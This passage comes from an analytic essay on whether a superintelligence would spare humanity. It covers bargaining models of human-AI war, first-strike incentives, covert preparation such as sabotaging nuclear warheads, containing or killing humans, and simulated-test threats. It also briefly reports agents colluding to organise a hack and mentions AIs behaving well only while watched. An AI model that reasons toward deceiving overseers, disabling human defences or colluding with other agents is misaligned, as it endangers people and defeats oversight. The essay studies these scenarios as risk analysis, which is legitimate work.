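A designer could instead ignore all creatures below some level of intelligence. A cutoff of 10¹³ connections would include humans but exclude most mammals. But a measure that ranks humans above ants because of their minds could also rank other beings above humans. *Moral extension risk* suggests that a superintelligence might favour beings that are to us as we are to animals, for instance because they are more intelligent and have a greater capacity for happiness. A being with 10¹⁷ connections would count as much as a thousand people on the proportional measure.

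A commenter on *Make Superintelligence Loving* describes the same dilemma. A system that loves individuals would probably replace humans with insects, while one that loves intelligence would replace them with superintelligences. The commenter concludes that for humans to survive, the system has to love humans specifically. The essay's author replies that any such specification would eventually fade, so it matters more to make early systems think far ahead. That would still leave open whether a system should count individuals, intelligence or something else.

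A superintelligence could also count information. In a discussion of *Moral value for sentient animals*, one commenter suggested that if all ants were copies of each other, 20 quadrillion of them would matter no more than one, so preserving species would matter more than preserving individual insects. A reply pointed out that ants form a family of over 12,000 species, while humans are a single, recent species with little genetic variety. Two random ants therefore differ more in their genes and bodies than two random people do. But people have far more complex minds, so whether ants or humans ranked higher would depend on which information the system counted.

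### Diversity as insurance

The best reply to these objections is that a system might keep many species for its own benefit, whatever it valued. *Non competitive superintelligence* applies to all living things the argument for keeping humans as a backup, though it calls this an intuition pump and not a proof.

Some ecological evidence supports the general idea. In 1994 David Tilman and John Downing reported that during a severe drought, Minnesota grassland plots with many plant species lost about half of their growth, while plots with very few lost more than four-fifths. The more species a plot had, the less each extra one helped.

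Suppose several species can break down dead wood, and a disaster would kill each of them with a probability of one half, independently of the others. With one species, the chance that decomposition continues after the disaster is 50 per cent. A second species raises this to 75 per cent, but going from ten species to eleven raises it only from 99.90 to 99.95 per cent. A superintelligence that wanted dead wood broken down would therefore keep several suitable species but not every one. Similarly, it would keep humans as insurance only for jobs that few other things could do. Even if humans could rebuild its machines, spare machines would be an alternative.

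Both essays also use the example of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, when small mammals and other species survived. Their survival was good for life as a whole, but it did not help *Tyrannosaurus*. A superintelligence that wanted to survive would be in the dinosaur's position. The survival of other species would console it only if it already identified with all life, so the example assumes the conclusion it is meant to support.

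Valuing diversity could even give an AI a reason not to keep humans. The commenter who mentioned indigenous communities also noted that an AI could have other AIs and a variety of animals for company, and that humans threaten all of them.

### The ecosystem scenario

Some Japanese researchers describe a future in which many species and AIs coexist without any single system aiming for balance. Takahashi (2023) calls this the ecosystem scenario in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. In this scenario, AI systems stop improving before any of them can dominate the rest, and they form a network of interdependent agents. Human life depends on the network so heavily that nobody can shut it down, as with the Internet today.

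Takahashi argues that greater intelligence might not bring dominance, because many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra variable doubles the work of predicting a rival, a system with a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more variables. But the scenario depends on a limit to what AI can achieve. It isn't a prediction that a system without that limit would choose to share the world.

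Inoue argues in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* that such a network might take human interests into account, "at least in a compromise-based manner". AIs would want to keep the network stable because its collapse would threaten their goals. Inoue admits that the network could still fail if agents seized short-term gains, used up shared resources or passed on one another's errors. The network could also survive while its members were replaced, just as farming continued after machines replaced horses.

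The idea goes back to a 2017 interview with the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*. He hoped for a society of augmented humans and public AIs in which people still controlled the basic direction. He argued that diversity improves the chances of survival because nobody knows beforehand which choices will succeed, though this means accepting that some will fail.

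Yamakawa extended this argument beyond humans. He thought people might come to care more about the survival of intelligence than that of the human race. Intelligence could spread through space as AI, as genetically modified beings, or as organisms that hibernate like water bears, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions. He acknowledged that this would mean "abandoning humanity", though he hoped people might continue in some other form, such as by being uploaded into AI. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose handing power to a society of digital life so that life itself can continue.

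## Balance of power between humans and AI systems

A superintelligence that had no use for humans might still spare them if it would lose more than it gained by attacking them. In the test for keeping a horse, this loss is the term D, the cost of getting rid of the animal. A balance of power exists when no party can destroy another without unacceptable losses to itself. Humans might be able to make an attack not worthwhile by themselves. Alternatively, rival AI systems might restrain one another, or a superintelligence might hold back because it feared stronger parties it did not know about.

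### The price of a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight, given that war destroys some of what they are fighting over. He imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, a fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

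The same reasoning applies to humans and an AI. Let everything at stake be worth 1, let p be the chance that the AI would win a war, and let c_A and c_H be what the war would cost the AI and humans. Fighting is worth p − c_A to the AI and 1 − p − c_H to humans. If the AI holds a share x in peacetime, both sides prefer peace when

p − c_A < x < p + c_H.

The most that humans can hold without giving the AI a reason to attack is therefore

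1 − p + c_A,

which is their own chance of winning plus the AI's cost of fighting them. If the AI would win with a probability of 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, humans can hold up to half of what is at stake. If it would win with a probability of 0.99 at a cost of 0.001, they can hold only 0.011, or about 1 per cent.

A one per cent share could still be enough for humans to live on. If the resource at stake is the 1.2 × 10²² tons of easily reachable solid matter in the inner Solar System, humans could hold about 1.3 × 10²⁰ tons. That is over a billion times the mass of the space habitats that Turchin proposed for everyone, but only about 2 per cent of the Earth's mass.

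The formula gives the largest share humans could hold, and an AI that bargained hard would leave them less. If humans would lose 0.3 by going to war, they would accept any share above 0.1 in the first case, and in the second case accepting almost nothing would be better for them than fighting.

Fearon's model fits a paperclip maximizer better than it fits most governments. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two sides can divide what they want. The maximizer values a 50% chance of 100 clips exactly as much as 50 clips for certain, and it can divide matter by the gram. Governments can want things that are much harder to divide, such as a throne.

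The AI could also change the numbers before it bargained. A commenter on the open letter by Miller and his co-authors describes an AI that could lose half of its infrastructure to nuclear weapons. It could build missile defences, encourage disarmament, or drug a technician into wiring the warheads so that they never explode, and it would attack only once people could no longer hurt it. Each of these preparations raises p or lowers c_A, and people might not notice until their maximum share had shrunk.

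Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states may go to war even when a better deal exists. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If both people in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and may lose an advantage by proving it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

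An AI would have the same difficulty. To convince people that it could defeat them, it might have to show them the software flaw it meant to exploit, which they would then repair. People with a secret way of shutting the AI down could not demonstrate it safely either.

### Promises made while power is shifting

The other reason is that a side that is growing stronger may be unable to make a binding promise. Suppose that controlling everything for a year is worth 1 to either side, and that each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so controlling everything for ever is worth 10. Suppose also that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on, and that a war reduces the humans' payoff by 1.

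If humans attack now, they can expect

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

If humans wait, a war next year will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to them, so the AI can then demand everything without giving them a reason to resist. Even if the AI lets them have everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 to them, so they do better to attack now.

Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 75 per cent for humans and 25 per cent for the AI. It would be worth 7.5 to humans and 2.5 to the AI, which can expect less than 2 from a war this year. But the AI would gain by breaking the agreement as soon as it was stronger, so humans have no reason to believe its promise. Fearon points out that a declining side in this position fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

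In general, humans do better to attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_H(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ is the AI's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance from next year on, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. In the example, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.01.

The speed of the change therefore matters. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power. If the AI's chance of winning rises only from 20 to 22 per cent in a year, the left side is 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.2 = −0.002, and humans have no reason to attack. The same is true of every later rise of two points. Slow growth prevents war in this model but does not preserve the balance, because the AI could still go from 20 to 90 per cent in 35 years, and the share it had to leave humans would shrink to zero.

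Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. People who gave an AI control of a power grid to avoid a conflict would likewise have less to bargain with in the next dispute.

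Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away some of its new strength. For example, an AI might leave people in charge of the factories that make its chips. This would reassure people only if the AI could not take the factories back, and an AI that kept getting more capable might well find a way to do so.

Even when the balance of power is steady, a large advantage in striking first can rule out every stable deal. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In many conflicts people keep agreements because they expect to meet again, but that doesn't restrain a gunslinger who can kill his rival, because a dead rival can't retaliate.

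Suppose an AI would win with a probability of 0.8 if it struck first and 0.3 if humans did, and that each side would lose 0.1 of everything at stake by fighting. The AI would need at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of everything to leave humans alone. Humans would win with a probability of 0.7 if they struck first, so they would need at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to leave the AI alone. These shares add up to 1.3, so no division could satisfy both sides. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case, since even the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. Humans and an AI could come closer to it, because the AI could prepare in secret and people could switch it off quickly if they acted in time.

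### Killing or containing a threat

People could still be dangerous to a superintelligence that had defeated them, because they might build a second one. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that taking people apart for materials would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every such attempt, especially as they would try to evade it. A commenter on the piece agrees that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

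One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares replies that people manage most threats without exterminating them, for example by vaccinating against diseases, fencing out large animals and signing treaties with enemies. These are good examples of containment, but people relied on it partly because they were unable to eliminate the threats. When people became able to eradicate smallpox, they did, and two laboratories now keep samples of the virus.

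Containing humans might also be easier than it sounds, because building a superintelligence has so far seemed to require large data centres and advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories. A system that controlled those factories would not need to watch all eight billion people equally closely, and it would need to watch even less if it moved a few hundred people into a habitat with no computers. The risk that humans build a rival is therefore a stronger reason to restrict their freedom than to kill them.

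Containment has the disadvantage that its risk continues from year to year. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that contained humans build a rival that defeats the system. Over 10,000 years the total risk is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

If an attempt to kill everyone had only a 0.5 per cent chance of going equally wrong, and no risk remained afterwards, killing humans would be safer for the system than keeping them alive. The comparison changes if the yearly risk from keeping them falls quickly, as Turchin expects once the system has spread across many stars. Humans would be in most danger before then, when the system could kill them but they could still threaten it.

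### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to prevent this conflict by changing the law. They start from a game in which each side can either attack the other or leave it alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A human "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI, which present law lets its owners do at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue that new criminal penalties for AIs would not help, because a system that already expects its owners to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

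They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. Such a right benefits the AI only at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then give people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain from each deal, and whichever side destroyed the other would lose the gains from all later deals.

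Suppose these later deals add 3,000 to what each side gets from peace, raising it to 6,000. An AI that expects humans to leave it alone now gets 6,000 by doing the same and only 5,000 by attacking. This improves on the gunslingers' position, because an attacker loses the trade even if nobody punishes it. But an AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so with these numbers each side would also need some trust that the other won't attack.

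The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein describe as roughly human-level, with a wide margin in both directions. They accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, but add that comparative advantage could keep humans valuable even to some superintelligent systems.

But gains from trade may not cover the cost of keeping a worker alive, as the fate of working horses showed. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* applies the point to sunlight, which a superintelligence could probably use more productively than humans could. Property rights would forbid the system to take the light, but it would have to obey them only if courts or armies could still restrain it.

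History has examples of stronger powers both sparing and conquering weaker ones. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and none of its neighbours has conquered it. One common explanation is that war usually costs more than trade, even for the stronger side. Much of a modern country's wealth also lies in its people's skills and willingness to work, which an invader cannot easily seize. A paperclip maximizer would want matter and energy, which it could easily seize. A closer parallel may be the Americas in the sixteenth century. A commenter in another discussion points out that Europeans could have bought large areas of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, but often took it by force anyway. The commenter allows that bargaining may have been harder for the Europeans than it would be for an AI that shared our language.

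### Rival AI systems

Several superintelligences might restrain one another even if humans could restrain none of them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a 2023 open letter by Miller and co-authors, argues that a system that killed people and took their possessions would alarm other AIs and make them less willing to trade with it, because it would have shown that it did not respect property. Sparing humans would have the opposite effect. *Epistle to the Successor*, the 2025 revision of the letter, makes an exception for a system that is certain of its future hegemony. This exception is important because a system without rivals would have no other AIs to reassure.

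Part of the letter's reply is that a superintelligence might create its own rivals. If it sent copies of itself to other stars, it could not supervise them closely, because a message to even the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive. Some of the copies might develop goals of their own. A system worried about this would benefit from a custom that agents do not destroy their creators, and it could help establish that custom by sparing the people who built it.

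The commenter who answered the letter as a squiggle maximizer asked why other unfriendly AIs should trust it less for killing humans. The commenter also suggested that AIs might merge their goals instead of dealing with one another through markets. For example, a squiggle maximizer and a paperclip maximizer could jointly build a successor that divided its resources between squiggles and paperclips in proportion to each maker's strength. Another commenter thought that AIs might be able to prove to one another that they would cooperate, using a fraction of a joule of computation. They would then have no reason to use far more energy keeping humans as a sign of good faith.

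Nobody knows whether such proofs are possible for systems this complicated. If they are not, an AI's past behaviour could be useful evidence to others. But they might learn little from its treatment of humans about how it would treat an equal. A system can reliably keep its agreements with powerful parties and still take what it wants from weaker ones. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. The treaty helped the two kingdoms avoid a conflict but gave the people living in those lands no rights.

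Readers raised a similar question in 2016 under a post by the economist Bryan Caplan. One expected AIs to form a society with its own Interpol, which would find and stop dangerous systems. A paperclip maximizer might then cooperate with the others rather than risk being turned off. Another reader objected that humans have no Interpol to protect squirrels, cockroaches or bacteria. A third answered that dogs, cats and horses were a better comparison, since laws protect them. The second reader replied that people protect those animals because they have feelings about them, and an AI might have no comparable feelings about people. An AI police force would have its own reason to stop a system that attacked other AIs, but it would need a further reason to protect humans.

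AIs might also cooperate against people instead of restraining each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to organise a hack.

Humans could still benefit from a rivalry between AIs if human support determined which side won. Suppose two AIs have a strength of 49 each, humans have 2, and any group with more than half of the total wins. Humans can decide a war between the AIs, so each AI has a reason to offer them good terms. But the two AIs could join forces and divide what humans own. If one AI grows to 60 while the other shrinks to 38, human help no longer affects who wins, and neither AI has much reason to offer humans anything.

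### Poland and other buffer states

The partitions of Poland show how strong powers can keep a balance among themselves by dividing a weak one. In the early 1770s, Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria. Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three took land from Poland, so that none gained too much on the others. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what remained. Poland had no independent state for most of the next 123 years.

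This was an example of what diplomats called compensation. A state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon describes as a way to avoid preventive wars. This can work well for the states that are compensated. Two superintelligences that wanted to avoid a war could similarly agree to take half of the Earth each.

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal examined whether Poland was typical. Of the 207 states she counted from 1816 on, 66 had ceased to exist, about three-quarters of them through violence. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to disappear. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer independent, but each fears that the other will take it first. This is close to the gunslingers' problem, except that the victim is a third party. Fazal's findings weaken the hope that rivalry between AIs would protect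 humans, since people living between two superintelligences would be in much the same position as a buffer state.

More encouragingly, very few states have died violently since 1945, and Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Weak states have therefore survived for decades beside much stronger ones. But the norm has depended on powerful states that had their own reasons to enforce it. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out. Fearon argues that the war aimed to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to put pressure on countries that needed it.

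An AI might defend humans for a similar reason, to keep a rival from getting the Earth's resources. But it could do this equally well by taking the resources first. The United States had reasons not to annex Kuwait, including public opinion and the norm against annexation, and a paperclip maximizer would need some other reason not to take the Earth's resources.

### Unknown watchers

A superintelligence that had defeated humanity and every known rival could still fear that something stronger was watching it. This fear would not necessarily fade as the system grew, because even the ruler of a galaxy could not be sure that nobody was more powerful. The fear therefore meets the last of the five conditions better than a threat from humans does.

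Miller and his co-authors suggest that extremely powerful aliens may be watching the Earth and may prefer the universe roughly as it is. Such aliens have evidently not objected to life here, but they might object to a machine that turned everything into paperclips. One commenter on the letter asked why aliens should be kind rather than sadistic. The commenter also thought an AI wanting to impress the aliens could invent an extinct species more to their taste, create some members of it, and present these as its makers.

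The reply was that aliens might already know about humans from radio signals. These travel at the speed of light, so an AI could not overtake them with a false account. This makes lying about humans riskier. However, people have been broadcasting for only about a century, so the signals have reached only stars within about 100 light years, in a galaxy some 100,000 light years across. The AI also cannot tell from the signals whether anyone is listening.

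The watchers could instead be running a test. Turchin recounts Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal. Nelson promised that if people built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs that might have existed and turn off any that destroyed the simulated humans. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not one of the simulations. Turchin notes that a rogue AI might not believe the promise, because it might doubt that anyone would build the friendly AI or that the friendly AI could model it accurately.

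There is also a problem with the penalty. A simulated AI that loses its simulated factories loses no real paperclips, so an AI that cares only about real ones might ignore the threat. The people running the test would have to offer it something real. Let s be the chance that it is in a test, k the share of its future output it would give up by sparing real humans, and r the reward that the testers would pay in real clips, as a share of the same output. It should spare humans if

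s × r > (1 − s) × k.

If k is one in a million (the share of resources Turchin asks for) and s is 1 per cent, the reward has to exceed about one ten-thousandth of everything the AI could have made. If s is 50 per cent, the reward only has to exceed one millionth of that total. A friendly AI that controlled a galaxy could provide either reward.

A comment on the counter-letter, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, gives a more practical reason to take tests seriously. An AI is trained in simulations, so it would naturally assume at first that its training has not ended. This is a good argument for a young system, which will have spent most of its existence in training, but it weakens as the system gathers evidence about where it is. The suspicion could also lead an AI to behave well only until it was confident that the test was over.

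The most ordinary possibility is a hidden trap. Miller and his co-authors warn the AI that someone may have planted code in it that will harm it if it attacks people. They compare humanity's apparent helplessness to a feigned retreat, in which soldiers pretend to flee to lure the enemy into a reckless pursuit. A young AI that did not understand its own workings might reasonably worry about this. A more capable one could search for the trap or build a successor from scratch. People who knew how to hide a reliable trap in a superintelligence would also be close to knowing how to control it, so they might not need to rely on its fear.

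The main objection to all these threats is that anyone can invent equally unlikely threats against an AI that does keep humans. Aliens might regard humans as pests and punish any AI that let them spread. Simulators might be testing whether the AI pursues its goal without distraction, and might turn it off if it stops to look after people. If the opposing threats cancel out, the AI can ignore all of them.

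Turchin replies that some of the chances are not small. He thinks the probability that an AI is in a simulation is probably above one half and may be above 99 per cent. But a simulation need not be a test of how the AI treats humans. If one simulation in a million is, an AI with a 99 per cent chance of being simulated has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being in such a test. Turchin also replies that the AI should put off the irreversible choice. This is the argument from option value again, and it works only while the AI expects to learn more about who is watching. It also does not answer the threat of a watcher that punishes delay.

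The open letter gives a better reason to think the threats do not cancel out. People are still alive, so if powerful watchers exist, they have not so far wanted humans dead enough to act. This is some evidence against watchers who hate humans. However, it is equally consistent with watchers who like humans, watchers who do not care, and no watchers at all, so it is only a slight reason to spare people.

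The AI might spare humans even if watchers who would punish killing were only slightly more likely than watchers who would punish sparing, because keeping people alive could require few resources. Turchin's habitats for everyone would use less than one part in 100 billion of the accessible matter in the inner Solar System. If either kind of watcher would destroy the AI for displeasing them, the AI would expect to make more paperclips by building the habitats as long as the difference between its chances of meeting each kind exceeded that fraction.

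However, a system that acted on such small probabilities would be easy to exploit. Any stranger could claim to speak for the simulators and demand a million paperclips. Turchin acknowledges that an AI might protect itself by ignoring all such offers and threats, including the ones that favour humans. An AI that took the simulators seriously would still have to guess what they wanted. Some might insist on a free and populous Earth, while others might be satisfied with 300 people in a space station.

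## The values these arguments assume

An AI would fear hidden simulators only if they could take away something it wanted. The other reasons to keep humans also depend on the AI's goals, and critics object that some of the arguments assume a goal without stating it. Such an argument starts with a system that wants information as a means to something else and ends with one that wants information for its own sake.

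Nearly every superintelligence would want to learn because knowledge would help it achieve its goals, but most would stop when learning no longer helped. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would study humans for ever has to assume that it values knowledge for its own sake.

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* openly assumes an AI whose only terminal goal is to learn and grow, and argues that this AI would protect people because they provide information, creativity and challenge. That may be right about this AI, but the instrumental convergence in the title is a claim about agents whose goals differ widely, and the essay considers only a goal that makes humans look useful.

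One way to spot the switch is to ask what the system would do with the information. If it would use the information to beat a rival that makes screwdrivers, its reason to keep humans ends when it wins. If it would do nothing further with the information, the argument has assumed a terminal goal.

### Four systems

How far each argument reaches depends on what the system wants.

| What the system wants | Information from humans | Option value | Fear of retaliation |
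|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Matters until the land would yield more clips | Matters until humans seem unlikely to prove useful | Matters while somebody could hurt it |
| As much knowledge as possible | Matters for as long as humans teach it more than other uses of the same matter | Matters for much longer, because it never finishes learning | Matters while somebody could hurt it |
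| One million paperclips | Hardly matters | Hardly matters | Matters until it finishes |
| Paperclips, and to a slight degree human welfare | Matters as it does to the paperclip maximizer | Matters for somewhat longer | Matters while somebody could hurt it |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic model of AI risk, points out that the paperclip maximizer would let people die without any hostility towards them.

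The arguments from information are strongest for a system that wants unlimited knowledge. But such a system would also have unlimited uses for the Earth, as the commenter who raised the digits of pi recognized. If it would learn 10 units of information a year by leaving the planet to people and 1,000 by covering it with computers and telescopes, it would cover the planet.

A system whose goal is to make a million paperclips needs about a ton of metal. It has no use for a village's wheat field, so the villagers are fairly safe, though the system has no reason to keep them. But Nick Bostrom has pointed out that if the system tries to make success as likely as possible, it could always use more resources to check its count, because there is always some chance that it miscounted. A modest goal therefore keeps people safe only if the system also accepts a small chance of failure, for example by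 stopping once it is 99.9 per cent certain of success.

A system that cares slightly about humans might spare them even if every instrumental argument failed. That would depend on how much it cares, what it cares about, and how much it would have to give up to spare them.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed building a knowledge-seeking system on purpose. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. He gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

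1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe.
2. An AI with this mission has to be curious about everything in the universe, including what will become of humanity.
3. Humanity is more interesting than rocks, as the Earth is more interesting than Mars.
4. Eliminating humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would lose the information associated with humanity.
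5. The AI would therefore prefer to watch humanity develop.

Musk called these outcomes probabilities and not certainties. He also said that humans would not control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

The fourth step is the best part of the argument, because a curious system might well get less from its billionth robot than from its first. Suppose the interest it gets from a subject grows with the square root of the resources it spends on it, so that four times the resources bring only twice the interest. If subject i gets a share xᵢ of the resources, the system wants the largest value of

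a₁√x₁ + a₂√x₂ + … ,

where aᵢ measures how interesting the subject is. The best shares are proportional to the squares of these numbers. If humans and identical robots are equally interesting, each gets half.

But the system need not make its robots identical. Suppose it can design a million different societies, each three times as interesting as humanity. Humanity's share is then

1 / (1 + 9 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

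Humanity's share of the reachable matter in the inner Solar System is more than enough for Turchin's space habitats but far too little for the Earth. A superintelligence with a taste for variety could therefore keep some humans in existence, which is more than critics of Musk usually grant. But those humans would lose their present planet, and the superintelligence would still want to use their share in whatever way it found most interesting.

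Patel similarly objected that humans are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. He also pointed out that people try to understand the universe but have not expanded the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. This is true, but people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, and the species is still endangered.

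In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi objects that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are different goals. A system whose only goal is to know where humanity will go could achieve it most easily by ensuring that humanity goes nowhere. He adds that being more interesting than rocks is not enough, since a maximizer would compare humanity with everything else it could make.

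Musk also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, "that's your daddy", and remind it to expand human consciousness. These remarks add a concern for humans in particular, even if they sound like a joke. The reminder would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough.

### What curiosity would reward

To make a system curious, a designer has to say what it should maximise. A system designed to predict people as accurately as possible would have an incentive to make them predictable, for instance by keeping them sedated, while one designed to seek surprises would have an incentive to make them less predictable.

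Suppose it watches a village where it expects an ordinary day with 99 per cent probability and an unusual one with 1 per cent. The average information it gets from watching is

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

If it cuts off the village's food and considers a hundred different reactions equally likely, it gets log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much.

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* worried that this kind of incentive could lead a curious AI to study contented people while it was still gaining power, and later put them into awful but new situations. The commenter quoted the adage that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Another Fortune article (2023) similarly compared Musk's plan to a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torment them.

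The adage that happy people are all alike may be wrong. Free and healthy people write symphonies and found odd religions, while hungry people tend to behave alike. But a system that wanted novelty would have no reason to choose between happiness and misery. It could try every variety of both, including kinds of suffering that have never occurred.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has a definition of curiosity that avoids some of these problems. He proposes rewarding a system for learning progress, which he measures by how much it improves its compression of the data:

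reward = length of description before learning − length after.

A system rewarded for each bit it saves by compressing data would get nothing from television static or a list of coin tosses, which are unpredictable but can't be compressed. It would get a large reward from studying people at first. If it compressed a record of village life from 1,000,000 bits to 400,000, its reward would be 600,000. If another year of study saved only 10,000 more bits, it would do better to study something else. It might also try to restore the rewards by changing how the villagers lived.

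### Simplicity, symmetry and truth

According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Schmidhuber also believed that an AI that preferred simplicity would love humans, because humans are so good at simplifying things. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with their example of an AI that loves symmetry, which would replace people with more symmetrical objects. It would not even need people to make symmetrical things such as car wheels, because it could make those itself. Similarly, an AI that loved simplicity could build better simplifiers than humans, and would presumably be one itself.

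They apply the same reasoning to truth, and suggest choosing a concrete measure of it and then asking what would score highest. One possible measure is the number of true statements made. If eight billion people each make a thousand a day, that is 8 × 10¹² a day. A chip that does a billion correct additions a second makes about 8.6 × 10¹³ true statements a day, more than ten times as many.

A designer could exclude sums and count only the kinds of truth that people tend to express. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that free and happy people would still not be the most efficient way to produce such truths. Their reply is convincing for any goal that humans merely happen to fit. It does not rule out a goal that concerns people's welfare directly, and they accept that an AI with such a goal could treat people well.

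They also doubt that a superintelligence would feel curiosity at all. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a chess program wins without the determination that drives a human player, and that an AI could likewise test hypotheses without finding anything fascinating. Musk could answer that he intends to build curiosity in, but he would then need a version of it for which living, free humans were the best subject.

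### Does intelligence bring wisdom?

*The Superwisdom Thesis* argues against the orthogonality thesis as follows:

1. Recognising patterns includes recognising what is better and worse, so intelligence and judgement cannot come apart.
2. Some things are objectively valuable, chiefly those that help the parts of complex systems to work together.
3. A system that improves itself must evaluate its goals as well as its code.
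4. It will drop any goal that conflicts with what it recognises as valuable.
5. Turning the Earth into computers would destroy complexity that took billions of years to evolve, so the system will preserve the Earth and its people.

The essay's main example of objective value is the hexagon. Hexagonal cells enclose a given area with about 7 per cent less wall than square ones, and any competent mind could check this. But that makes hexagons better only for someone who wants to save wax, and knowing the best way to reach every goal does not settle which goals to have. A beekeeper who wanted more wax to sell would prefer squares.

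Step 4 has a related problem. Suppose the paperclip maximizer considers replacing its goal with a love of complexity. It expects 10³⁰ clips if it keeps its present goal and 10²⁰ if it changes, so it keeps the goal. It might agree that the goal is arbitrary and still keep it, just as a father can know that he loves his own children partly because of an accident of birth and still not want to stop.

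Some philosophers would reply that this assumes what it sets out to prove. On their view, anyone who fully understood that suffering is bad would be moved to prevent it, so a true superintelligence could not remain indifferent. This dispute is unsettled. The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so even if it is true, most of the AIs that people build might have decent goals.

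Even if objective values exist, they would support keeping humans only if they favoured humans. *The Superwisdom Thesis* argues that people are valuable largely because their longing for something greater leads them to create superintelligence. But people would already have done this by the time they needed protection from it, just as Butler's machines would no longer need people once the machines could reproduce. A preference for complexity could also favour replacing human society with something more complex.

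### Systems that are not relentless

A more modest doubt is whether AIs will maximise anything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that perfect utility maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system. Real systems fall between a thermostat and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She imagines a house-tidying robot made entirely of fixed reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would tidy reliably without ever looking for a drastic new way to do so.

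Grace argues that customers may prefer such systems. An employer usually wants someone who does the job predictably, and a company might want an AI that makes good plans for its shops without considering how to control customers' brains. She also expects many systems to have short-term goals. An AI that cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game acquiring resources.

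AIs act much more like agents than they did in 2022, so her house-tidying robot is now a less natural illustration of the technology. The economic pressure she describes still exists, because a system that does its task in alarming ways is a poor product.

If Grace is right, people are safer, but the instrumental arguments for keeping them also become weaker. Suppose a system counts each year 1 per cent less than the year before. It would value a benefit a thousand years from now at

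0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

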